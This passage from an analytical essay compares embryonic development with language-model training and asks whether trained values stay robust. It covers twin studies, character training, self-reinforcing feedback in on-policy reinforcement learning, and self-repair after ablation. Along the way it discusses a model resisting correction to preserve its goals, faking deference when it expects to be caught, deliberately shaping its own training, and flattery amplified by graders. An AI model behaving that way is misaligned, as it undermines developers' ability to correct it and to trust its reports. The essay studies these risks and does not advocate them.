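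Identical twins provide a more direct test of buffering, since they have the same genes and usually the same home. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied eight values in 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with their parents. The correlation between identical twins ranged from 0.19 for security to 0.50 for benevolence. Because the questionnaire was imprecise, even twins with exactly the same values would have shown a correlation of only about 0.7, but the observed correlations are well below that.

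After correcting for this imprecision, Kandler and colleagues attributed an average of 37% of the differences between children to genes and 50% to influences that twins do not share, such as separate friends or chance. Parents' values, passed on through upbringing, accounted for about 1%. Parents could still influence their children, because if they all taught kindness, they would raise the average without creating differences. But children with the same genes and the same parents develop noticeably different priorities, so development doesn't fully cancel the effects of whatever small accidents separate them.

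Other twin studies give quite different estimates. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies, reports that statistically significant estimates of the genetic share ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. In *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a study of 695 Australian twins, the genetic share ranged from 10.8% for power to 38% for conformity. Environment best explained differences in achievement, which had one of the largest genetic shares among the German children. The estimate for any single value is therefore not very reliable.

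The genetic share, or heritability, also can't establish by itself whether a trait is buffered. It is a ratio:

$$h^2=\frac{V_G}{V_G+V_E}$$

If the genetic and environmental variances are both 1, heritability is 50%. If strong buffering reduces both to 0.01, it is still 50%. The essay *Heritability* uses the example of how many arms people have. Genes cause people to have two, but the heritability can be low because hardly anyone has a different number. Evidence of buffering has to come from how much people vary overall.

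On that measure, values fall somewhere between arms and hairstyles. The German children rated descriptions of people from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". Benevolence averaged about 4.8 and power about 2.4, with standard deviations of about 0.9 and 1.2. Most children put helping others well above being in charge, but by very different margins. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found a similar mixture of agreement and variation among about 2,500 adults in Britain and the United States. Concern about harm to others was high at every age, and many scores were near the top of the scale. Loyalty, respect for authority, purity and a belief in proportional rewards were stronger in older people, with a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between the youngest and oldest. Concern about harm may look more uniform than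 it is, though, because people who give the maximum score may still differ in how strongly they feel.

People agree fairly well that kindness matters more than dominance, but much less on how to weigh loyalty against equality or whose suffering counts. If developers need only the values people agree on, the human record is moderately encouraging. But these people all had human brains, and nearly all grew up in families, so the record covers a narrow range of disturbances, and we can't infer from it how a learner without a human brain or a family would turn out.

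Some researchers who study human learning see the variation in how caring people are as good news. Picking out the most caring person in a thousand takes about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, since $2^{10}=1024$. If so little selection finds someone far kinder than average, a modest change to the learning process might produce a similarly caring AI. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the same amount of selection would also find the least caring person in a thousand, so an equally modest change might produce an AI that cares very little. A company may also run millions of copies of one model, so it can't count on differences between individuals to balance out.

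### Human text as a route to human values

Even if human values arose by accident, a model doesn't have to repeat the history of primates or the rise of Christianity, because it can learn from the large amount people have written about those values. Turner's problem also becomes easier. A genome has no way to point to the concept of honesty in a newborn brain, but developers can use the word "honesty" with a model that has seen it in millions of contexts. A learner must be able to represent what it values, and models can probably already do this for most of the values developers care about.

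A model that can represent a value doesn't necessarily act on it. A successful con artist, for example, understands what the victims care about. Human text includes the thoughts of both cruel and kind characters, and a model has to predict both equally accurately. Pretraining therefore makes many characters reachable, including but not limited to the one developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems.

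The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{knows the values})\times P(\text{is moved by them}\mid\text{knows them})$$

If the first is 0.99 and the second 0.5, the result is about 0.5, and better knowledge can hardly raise it. Passing a difficult ethics exam shows that a model's first number is high, but most of the disagreement is about the second.

Pretraining data can influence how a model acts as well as what it knows. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on collections of text that differed in how they portrayed AI. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could choose between a good and a bad action. Adding artificial documents about AIs that behave well cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about AIs that behave badly increased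 it. Post-training reduced these differences without removing them.

This is good evidence that developers can make a target more reachable by changing a model's training data. It is also evidence against strong buffering, since the models' choices shifted a lot when the data changed. The experiment doesn't establish the models' motives, since they may only have learned that stories about AIs usually continue that way.

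### Choosing an easier target

Developers can choose a target that training is more likely to reach, instead of aiming at the whole of human values. One option is a character that people can describe in writing. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that describes the character the company hopes Claude will have and explains why. The constitution relies more on judgement than on strict rules. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, including to create and compare example answers.

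A written character has practical advantages over "human values" as a training target. Developers can check whether they agree on the text before training starts, and they can compare the model's behaviour with it afterwards. But the text leaves most situations uncovered, and the model has to fill the gaps from what it learned in pretraining. Two models could therefore fit the text equally well and still disagree about a case it doesn't cover.

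In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) show that training can produce a wide range of characters. They wrote short constitutions for 11 characters and fine-tuned three fairly small models to adopt each one, first on answers written in character and then on texts in which the model reflected on itself. When a prompt told the model to drop its character, the trained characters held up better than ones set by instructions alone. The same method worked for a deeply caring character and for a malevolent one, so being reachable by training doesn't make a character a good target. For these models at least, the choice of character was largely up to the developers. How well such characters survive further training is a separate question.

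Another option is to aim for a model that accepts correction. It wouldn't need the right values from the start, because people could notice its mistakes and retrain it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, partly because training might have given the model mistaken values that nobody has noticed. Accepting correction is easier to describe than everything people care about, and a model that mostly accepts it may let its developers fix its remaining flaws.

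Deference may still be a hard target to reach. An AI that strongly wants some outcome has a reason to avoid being changed, since a changed version might no longer pursue it. Training for deference then has to overcome that incentive. A model might also accept correction only because it expects to be caught if it resists, and even a sincerely deferential model would be only as good as whoever corrected it.

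Having several acceptable targets can help a great deal. Suppose developers would be satisfied with any of three, that each has a 50% chance of being reachable, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one is reachable is $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5%. If the developers can identify a reachable one, their expected success rises from 48% to about 83%:

$$0.875\times0.95+0.125\times0.01\approx0.83$$

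This is probably too optimistic, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. If training can't make a model care about honesty, it may not make the model care about accepting correction either. If all three targets are reachable or unreachable together, having three is no better than having one. The developers also need tests that show whether a model is motivated by its values. With tests that measure only knowledge, they might settle on the target the model is best at talking about.

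Trying one target after another also makes AI development more like evolution and reintroduces the selection effect. A company that drops every target its training fails to reach will eventually have a high success rate on the targets it keeps. For example, a company that wanted an honest model but settled for a polite one could truthfully report that its training succeeds 95% of the time.

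## Learners that influence their own training

A language model's behaviour can change the data and rewards that shape its values. An embryo has no such influence, because the selection that shaped its development acted on its ancestors. According to the fourth objection, this difference makes embryos a poor guide to AI. If a model earns high ratings by flattering people, training will make it flatter them more, so an early error may grow, whereas an early error in an embryo would shrink.

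Stated this way, the objection compares two different kinds of influence. Selection on ancestors corresponds to a laboratory's choice of training recipe, whereas data and rewards act within a single training run, as food and temperature act on a single embryo. Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, separates the two kinds in animals. An organism can alter its surroundings in ways that affect which individuals survive and reproduce, or in ways that affect how it or its offspring develop. These effects can depend on different features of the same surroundings. For example, chemicals from a predatory larva cause water fleas to grow protective helmets, but the larva itself determines which fleas get eaten. A fair test of the objection must consider both kinds of influence.

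### Influence on selection

Animals affect the selection that acts on their species. A beaver's dam creates a lake, and living in the lake changes which beavers do well. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, call this niche construction. Their best-researched human example is dairy farming. Once people kept animals for milk, adults who could digest lactose had an advantage, and the genes responsible spread. In mathematical models, this kind of feedback can slow evolution or make a change speed itself up.

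Biologists disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right. *The Niche Construction Perspective*, a critical appraisal, compares the arrival of dairy farming to a change in climate because both alter which genes natural selection favours. On either view, the feedback from dairy farming changed the genes of later generations, not those of the first dairy farmers.

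Certain genes also bias their own inheritance. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a chromosome goes to about half its offspring. Segregation Distorter, a group of genes in fruit flies, kills sperm that carry a vulnerable version of the other copy, so a male can pass it to nearly all his offspring. Mice have a similar set of genes, the t-haplotype. *Genome rearrangements and pervasive meiotic drive cause hybrid infertility in fission yeast* reports that when a male mouse has one copy, over 95% of his working sperm carry it. Such genes can spread even if they harm the animal, much as training could strengthen a bad habit in a model if the habit happened to earn rewards.

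Yet Segregation Distorter stays below a frequency of 10% in wild populations. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed it into 90 strains of flies from North Carolina and counted how many offspring inherited it. More than half of the strains carried other genes that suppressed it. Males with one strong suppressor had about twice as many offspring as males without it (225 compared with 104), probably because more of their sperm survived. Selection therefore favours suppressors wherever the distorter is common enough to do damage. Nothing in AI training automatically suppresses self-reinforcing faults, so developers would have to look for them and penalize them.

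Biased inheritance affects which genes reach the next generation, but it does not let an embryo select its own genes, so the premise holds as a claim about selection.

### Influence on development

The premise is weaker as a claim about development, even for bodies. An embryo's muscles help shape its joints by pulling on the growing skeleton. *Compressive stress gradients direct mechanoregulation of anisotropic growth* describes experiments in which chick embryos paralysed with drugs grew thigh bones with unusually narrow ends. In other animals without working muscles, some joints fused. But an embryo's movements help complete the usual skeleton rather than produce a new kind.

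The nervous system provides a closer parallel to training, because a developing brain produces some of its own training data. Before an animal can see, cells in its retina fire in waves. Neighbouring cells tend to fire together, so the pattern shows which cells are close to each other, and the brain uses it to refine its map of the retina. *Spontaneous Afferent Activity Carves Olfactory Circuits* recounts Galli and Maffei's finding that retinal cells fire spontaneously in rat fetuses. In mice, the waves run from the first days after birth until the eyes open about two weeks later.

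In *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry*, Arroyo and Feller (2016) review experiments showing that the pattern of retinal activity matters in mice, not just the amount. When researchers used light to make both eyes of young mice fire together, the connections from the two eyes did not separate properly. They did separate when the eyes fired at different times. In mice with a mutation that disrupts retinal waves, restoring the amount of activity helped to separate the eyes' connections but did not repair the map. Different features of the pattern may matter in ferrets.

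An embryo's own behaviour can canalize its development. Mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator prefer the call of a mallard mother to that of another species, although they have never heard either. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) showed that this preference, which looks innate, depends on the sounds that ducklings make themselves, starting before they hatch. Ducklings that Gottlieb had prevented from vocalizing could learn to prefer another species' call, even with the mallard call available. Hearing themselves or their siblings normally protects ducklings against this. Gottlieb criticized Waddington for attributing canalization to genes alone and argued that ordinary experience can produce it too.

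The ducklings' feedback is useful because their calls share features with their mother's. If they made the wrong sounds, the same process might buffer the wrong preference. Ducklings inherit a suitable call from ancestors that survived, whereas a model starts reinforcement learning with whatever habits its earlier training produced.

Children have much more influence over what they learn. Scarr and McCartney (1983) proposed in *How People Make Their Own Environments* that a child's genes become linked to the child's surroundings in three ways. The link is passive when, for example, parents who love reading pass on their genes and fill the house with books. It is evocative when a child's temperament affects how other people respond, and active when children seek out friends, hobbies and ideas that suit them. They expected the passive link to weaken between infancy and adolescence, and the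 active one to strengthen as children gained more choice.

There is evidence for such links, although some researchers dispute parts of the theory. Plomin (2014), in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*, cites a review of 55 studies in which genes explained an average of 27% of the differences between people on 35 measures of their environments. Plomin also quotes the psychologist John Loehlin, who compared acquiring social attitudes to eating in a cafeteria. Nobody inherits an opinion about royalty, but genes may affect which of the available opinions a person picks. As people get older, they also choose between environments that offer different sets of opinions.

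Self-influence of this kind could make small differences grow. Dickens and Flynn proposed that a child with a slight genetic advantage in intellectual ability attracts or seeks more stimulation, which increases the advantage, and so on. Austerberry, Fearon and colleagues (2024), in *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors*, looked for this in 561 adopted children, who had not inherited their genes from the parents raising them. Children whose birth mothers had done better intellectually and academically received slightly more warmth from their adoptive mothers at ages 6 and 7, and from their adoptive fathers at 7. But the extra warmth did not explain how well the children later did in language or schoolwork. The study shows that a learner can influence its environment without starting a measurable feedback loop, though it covers ability rather than values,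 and only some of the ways in which children could affect their surroundings.

The premise therefore fits bodies better than minds. An embryo's movements mostly help form a normal body, while a child's choices can change what the child later learns and cares about. Since the objection is about values, human minds are the better comparison, and most people develop recognizably human values even though they choose many of their own experiences. But children cannot easily change the innate rewards that guide their learning, and they grow up among adults who have their own opinions. How much an AI can influence its training depends on its developers.

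### Learning from one's own answers

During pretraining, a model has about as little influence on what it learns from as an embryo does, because the next word in a document is the same whatever the model predicted. The same is true of fine-tuning on a fixed set of example answers. A model begins to influence its own training in on-policy reinforcement learning, where it learns from answers its current version has just produced. In one common form, the model answers the same question several times, and a grader scores each answer. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, and the updated model produces the next batch.

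The model's existing habits therefore determine which answers it can learn from. If it gives a particular answer with probability $p$, the chance of that answer appearing at least once among eight is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

Training can reward an answer only if the model gives it. An answer the model gives 1% of the time appears in about 8% of groups, and one it gives 30% of the time appears in about 94%.

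Two hypothetical models are trained on a question that neither can answer. Each model produces answers in groups of eight, and the grader awards 1 point for admitting ignorance and 0 for guessing. If one answer in a group admits ignorance, the average score is 1/8, so the admission scores well above average and becomes more likely. If all eight answers are guesses, they all score 0, and training doesn't favor any of them. The first model admits ignorance 30% of the time, so it gets useful feedback from nearly every group. The second does so 1% of the time and gets useful feedback from about one group in 13.

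With enough training, the second model can catch up. Over 1,000 groups it would admit ignorance about 80 times even if it learned nothing, and each rewarded admission makes another more likely. Training could then correct the difference between the two models, leaving them equally honest. Very rare answers are harder to recover, since one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only about an 8% chance of appearing even once in those 1,000 groups.

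A model can also learn to give a mediocre answer instead of a better one. Suppose the grader gives 0.5 points for a vague answer. If the second model already gives many vague answers, it will quickly learn to give more of them, and its admissions of ignorance may fall from 1% to 0.1%. They would then appear in fewer than 1% of groups. The first model admits ignorance often enough for training to reinforce this higher-scoring answer, so it would probably learn to give it every time. This path dependence comes from the models' own behaviour, since the questions and the grader are the same for both.

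This limit isn't absolute, because training a model on some questions can change its answers to others. Rewarding honesty on easier questions might make the second model more honest on this one. Developers can also write the missing answer themselves and fine-tune the model on it, but only if they notice it is missing.

### Models as writers, graders and researchers

Models can also influence training by producing or judging the data used. A model's habits can then affect its later versions, and other models trained on its outputs may acquire some of its traits.

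Quintin Pope, who generally considers evolution a poor guide to AI, warned in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that models refining their own training data could create "strange feedback loops" that lead them away from human-compatible values. But Pope thought the risk was manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, which is fairly predictable. Language models also learn from an enormous variety of internet text, and the usual methods of shaping their behaviour still work. Pope was less sure about the long-term effects of training future models on the outputs of current ones.

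Pope's first reason is more reassuring about one round of training than about many. If a model learns from slightly flattering examples, it will predictably become a little more flattering, and may then write more flattering examples for its successor. The second reason depends on how varied the text is. Millions of people make different mistakes, many of which may cancel out, but one model can repeat the same mistake in every document it writes.

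Graders can share mistakes too. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of misleading answers. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same answers, 10% do. Adding a second grader helps only if it has different weaknesses, and a grader descended from the model it judges may share that model's weaknesses.

Models can also help build their successors. Pope discussed this in 2023 as a possible cause of rapid progress, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code. Pope expected many technical improvements to have little effect on values. For example, Pope thought that switching to a different version of gradient descent would hardly change how nice a model was, whereas changing the data could. Pope listed eight methods for aligning or studying models and eleven recent technical advances, and did not expect any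 of the advances to seriously undermine any of the methods, even though the researchers behind the advances had not been trying to avoid such conflicts. Pope still recommended testing pairs from the two lists.

This is a good reason not to worry much about a model that makes training faster, but a weaker reason for confidence in one that decides which documents to keep, which behaviour to reward or which tests its successor must pass. Such a model would influence both its successor's training and the selection of training recipes, and no embryo has comparable power over its descendants. A model that understood its situation might also try to influence its own training deliberately.

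### When feedback corrects and when it amplifies

Influence over training does not by itself make values unstable. Let $d_n$ be how far a model is from its target after $n$ rounds of training, and suppose that each round multiplies this deviation by the same number $g$:

$$d_{n+1}=g\,d_n$$

For example, a model might flatter users in 10% of its answers when the target is 0%, so $d_0=0.1$. If the graders penalize flattery and $g$ is 0.8, the deviation falls to about 0.01 after ten rounds. If they slightly prefer flattering answers and $g$ is 1.1, it grows to about 0.26. In Mitteroecker and Stansfield's equation for skull growth, a $g$ of 0.8 corresponds to a canalization strength of 0.2, and a $g$ of 1.1 to a strength of −0.1, which pushes a trait further from its normal path.

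A single model could receive both kinds of feedback. A program that checks proofs would penalize false mathematical claims, while users who enjoy praise might reward the same model for exaggerating the quality of their essays. Measuring how truthful the model is in mathematics would then reveal little about how truthful it is when judging essays.

Developers can shrink a deviation that would otherwise grow. If $g$ is 1.1, removing slightly more than 9% of the deviation each round is enough. If they remove 30%, the combined multiplier is $1.1\times0.7=0.77$, and a deviation of 0.1 falls below 0.01 within ten rounds. However, they have to be able to measure the deviation. If they rely on a grader that has learned to reward flattery, the model may appear to improve while it gets worse.

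Even corrective feedback can leave an error in place if something keeps adding to it. Suppose $g$ is 0.8 but biased data add 0.02 to the deviation in every round. The deviation then settles where the amount removed equals the amount added:

$$d=\frac{0.02}{1-0.8}=0.1$$

The model would stay at its original level of flattery indefinitely. More rounds of the same training would not help, but better data would.

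Using a fixed set of honest answers written by people as the training target keeps the standard the same from one round to the next. If each new model instead learns to match the previous model's answers, the standard changes with the models, and the series could gradually drift away from what the developers wanted even if each model copied its predecessor almost perfectly.

### Preserving good values and bad ones

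Self-influence could be an advantage if a model starts with good values. An honest model would tend to write honest examples and give dishonest answers low scores. If it helped with research, it might point out that a proposed reward encouraged lying. Its influence would then keep later development close to the right target, as the ducklings' calls do. On this view, developers have to get a model's values right once, and the model can help keep them right as it becomes more capable.

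The same process would also preserve bad values. A model that likes to please people might give high scores to pleasing answers, much as an honest model would favour honest ones. The ability to preserve values makes the initial model's values more important, but no more likely to be good.

Suppose each new model has an 80% chance of having good values, and a laboratory builds ten in succession. If each model's values form independently, the chance that all ten are good is only about 11%, since $0.8^{10}\approx0.107$, but a bad model will probably have a good successor. If each model instead passes its values on perfectly, later models can't lose good values or recover from bad ones, so there is an 80% chance that all ten are good and a 20% chance that all ten are bad. The expected number of good models is eight in both cases.

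It also makes testing the first model especially valuable. Suppose a test passes every good model and catches 90% of bad ones. Among first models that pass, about 98% will have good values:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times0.1}\approx0.98$$

If preservation were perfect, the later models would inherit those values. Developers would need to run the test before the model gained much influence over its successors, and without relying on the model's own judgement of its values.

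A model's values are unlikely to be entirely good or bad. It might care about honesty as its developers intended but have a flaw that nobody has noticed, such as giving too little weight to people who rarely appear in its training data. If the model tried to preserve all its values, it would preserve the flaw too, unless one of those values was accepting correction.

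## Robustness of structure and skill in trained networks

Defenders of the analogy can reply to all four objections by arguing that trained networks are already robust in some of the ways embryos are, without any evolutionary history. The evidence is strongest for the structures that form inside a network and the skills it acquires. Researchers have tested both by repeating training with new random seeds and by damaging finished networks.

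### Similar structures from different seeds

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the development of a small language model with about 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, which are units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token in a sample of text, they measured how much each head helped or hindered the prediction of that token. This gave every token a list of 16 numbers, which they used to draw a map that placed tokens with similar lists close together. Biologists map the cells of an embryo in the same way, using lists of gene activity.

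Early in training, the different kinds of token were jumbled together on the map. By the end they had sorted into bands, with word endings along one side and numbers near the middle. A large change came between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the model got much better at repeating pairs of tokens, a skill researchers call induction. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, "cat" becomes a good guess after the next "the". The tokens that depend on induction moved away from the rest.

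Wang and colleagues compared four models trained from different random seeds. The models developed in much the same way and ended with similar maps, although different heads did the same job in different models. Wang and colleagues call the shared arrangement a "body plan" and attribute it to the models' common network design and data. These models were tiny, and the mapping method can distort distances. But *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports similar agreement on a different measure. The pattern of similarities between a model's layers correlated at about 0.99 between seeds.

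Models with similar structures can still make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared predictions directly, using five seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. If two models give the next token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$, the difference between them is

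$$D(p,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

which is 0 when they agree completely. This difference went through four phases:

| Training steps (approximate) | Difference between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Very little; all tokens still look about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the preceding text |
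| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | Induction, among other skills |

The larger models became more alike in the last phase, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as when they started. If the trend continues with size, today's models should be even more alike, but this is uncertain because they are much larger than 410 million weights.

The models' loss fell throughout, even while their predictions were moving apart. This can happen in a toy case where the next word in a sentence is "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. Two untrained models give equal probability to all 50,000 tokens, so they agree perfectly and each has a loss of about 10.8. Later, one gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and the other does the reverse. Each model's loss has fallen to about 0.92, but the difference between their predictions has risen from 0 to 0.83.

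Agreement also depended on the kind of word. Models trained from different seeds converged well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They converged less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they started. Averaging over ordinary text can therefore make models look more alike than they are on the words that carry most of the content.

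### The role of the training recipe

Some training runs fail. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained with an ordinary recipe and different seeds. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

How much a network's starting weights matter also depends on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers whose random starting weights ranged from very small to very large. With plain gradient descent and small steps, accuracy on new images fell from 85% for the smallest starting weights to 59% for the largest, although every network had learned at least 99.5% of its training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly helped. With Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately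 for each weight, the gap was about 4 percentage points. With a well-tuned version of the plain method, the gap disappeared and accuracy rose to 94%.

The settings that removed the influence of the starting weights were largely ones that engineers already use to improve accuracy. Robustness was a by-product, much as it is in enzyme chains that natural selection has tuned for high output. This supports the claim that networks can become robust without anyone selecting for robustness. But "deep learning is robust" is too broad, because some of the robustness comes from training recipes that people kept after years of trial and error.

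### Language drift in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, all seeds of a model learn to predict the same text. Reinforcement learning constrains their outputs less, and Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that it can make them diverge. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewarded only a correct answer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on written solutions. They used five seeds for each model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

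To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and asked other models to guess the answer from what remained, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned from written solutions, even when the versions compared were similarly accurate. One Llama model, for instance, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Models trained from the same starting point with other seeds also had more trouble following the reasoning learned through reinforcement.

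Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. That is plausible, but the test can't fully distinguish private dialects from reasoning that is unclear to every reader.

Qwen showed no such drift, and its seeds understood one another better after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Before training, its first or last answer was correct about 61% of the time, and much of what it had to learn was to stop after answering. After training, its accuracy was 79%. Llama's accuracy rose from about 8% to 23% and Gemma's from 3% to 12%, so both had to find new ways of solving problems. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of this search. They tested only small models on one set of problems.

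Their mathematical argument explains why the drift is possible. If $x$ is a question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward on that question is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

Any wording of $z$ that leads to the answer $y$ earns the same reward. Rewarding answers alone therefore sets no upper limit on how far the wording can drift, whereas fine-tuning limits drift because its written examples keep the language close to a fixed standard. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, but the proof doesn't show whether the loss would be large enough to matter.

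The Llama and Gemma runs became more accurate while their language diverged, so seeds can converge on the same answers while diverging in whatever the reward doesn't measure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a related pattern in pretraining, in which different language models learned similar internal representations of numbers from text. But when researchers trained networks only to add three-digit numbers, a task that can be learned without these representations, one seed generalized to new sums and another never did better than chance.

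### Removing parts of a finished network

Researchers also test robustness by removing part of a trained network, usually by replacing its output with what it produces on unrelated text. An early study of GPT-2 Small found that when certain attention heads were removed, "backup" heads seemed to perform their function instead. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

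McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that a network can compensate for a removed layer even if it was trained without dropout. They tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed a layer of attention heads, a later one often contributed more to the correct answer. Other late layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score that removing a layer would otherwise have caused.

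This result puzzled McGrath and colleagues because the model never loses a layer in normal use, so using weights to protect against that seems wasteful. They suggested that gradient descent might occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would favor tolerance of such failures, but they stressed that this was a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. Repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the damaged model did better than the intact one. Part of the repair came from a routine step that rescales the network's internal signal. Removing a head tends to shrink the signal, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Another part came from neurons that normally cancel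 some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all the repair, and thought that some apparent repair might be an accident of pushing a network into states it never normally enters.

### A counterweight that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation: the parts of a network that seem to respond to damage are doing what they always do. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the correct verdict. They varied this signal by degrees, using a dose $\lambda$ of 1 to leave it intact, 0 to remove it and −1 to reverse it. At each dose, they measured how much other parts of the network supported the correct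 verdict.

A backup that switches on in an emergency would stay at its usual level until the damage was serious, and then rise. What they mostly found was a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is a part's support for the verdict, $a$ is the support that does not depend on the main signal, and $\gamma$ is a fixed number. If $\gamma$ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. If $\gamma$ is positive, the part is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 parts tested, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses, typically to within 9% of each part's range. The magnitude of $\gamma$ tended to be larger for parts that the network's weights connected more strongly to the main neurons.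 The same responses appeared in base models, before post-training.

Some apparent repair comes from overestimating how much the removed part was contributing. In a worked example, the main neuron adds 5 points to the correct verdict, a counterweight subtracts 2, and the rest of the network adds 4, for a total of 7. Removing the main neuron leaves the counterweight with nothing to oppose, so the total falls to 4. The drop is 3 points instead of 5, which looks like 40% repair. But the counterweight has not helped the damaged network, because without it the intact total would have been 9 and the damaged total would still be 4.

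The finding comes from one kind of question, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output favours or suppresses words such as "true" and "lie". The share of counterweights may therefore differ elsewhere. The lines also bend once the signal is more than fully reversed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) identifies backup heads by how much their importance grows when the main heads are removed. This measure agreed with the observed repair in 11 of 12 tests, but either a counterweight or a true backup could show this growth.

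The models tolerated a lot of damage, even if nothing gets repaired. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in the most important neurons, the margin in favour of the correct verdict shrank by 53% to 57% but stayed positive on average, because the rest of the network carried enough information to outweigh the false signal. Network design also helps, because each layer in most modern networks adds to a running total instead of replacing it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) explains that such a network behaves like a collection of shallower ones, so removing one block of layers does little harm.

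### How organisms compensate for a lost gene

Organisms can also tolerate the loss of many genes. According to the review *Genetic compensation*, only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory, and losing one gene may matter little if another has an overlapping function. This overlap resembles the spread of information across a trained network.

Some organisms, however, react to damage. Zebrafish with a mutation in the gene *egfl7* develop without obvious defects, but embryos have severely malformed blood vessels when researchers block the same gene's product with a drug-like molecule. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that this is likely because the mutants increase the activity of related genes, while the treated embryos do not. The breakdown of faulty messenger RNA from the mutated gene triggers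 this increase. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element is sufficient* notes that if the whole gene is missing, there is no faulty RNA and no such response. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a case in a roundworm where the response switches on a related gene in the intestine, outside the tissue where that gene is mainly active.

The cell thus detects a particular sign of damage and changes what it does. How a gene fails can matter more than how much protein is lost. In the networks Ahmad and colleagues studied, the response depended on how much of the signal was lost, and nothing had to detect the loss. The fly embryo is a closer biological match, since *Krüppel* and *knirps* repress *hunchback* in normal development as well as after a disturbance. But that repression actually makes the *hunchback* border vary less, whereas a counterweight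 in a network may only make a part look less important when that part is removed.

The changes in gene activity that follow a mutation sometimes make its effects worse, and they may not last. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports a response in human nerve-cell precursors that appeared early in their development and was undetectable later.

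### What this does to the evolutionary objection

The damage experiments weaken the claim that robustness requires a long history of selection. These models did not come from a lineage selected for surviving the loss of a layer, and their developers did not train them to tolerate missing neurons. The tolerance seems to follow from how the networks are built and trained, so it is an example of intrinsic robustness. It is arguably a better example than the simulated gene networks, in which selection removed failures for hundreds of generations.

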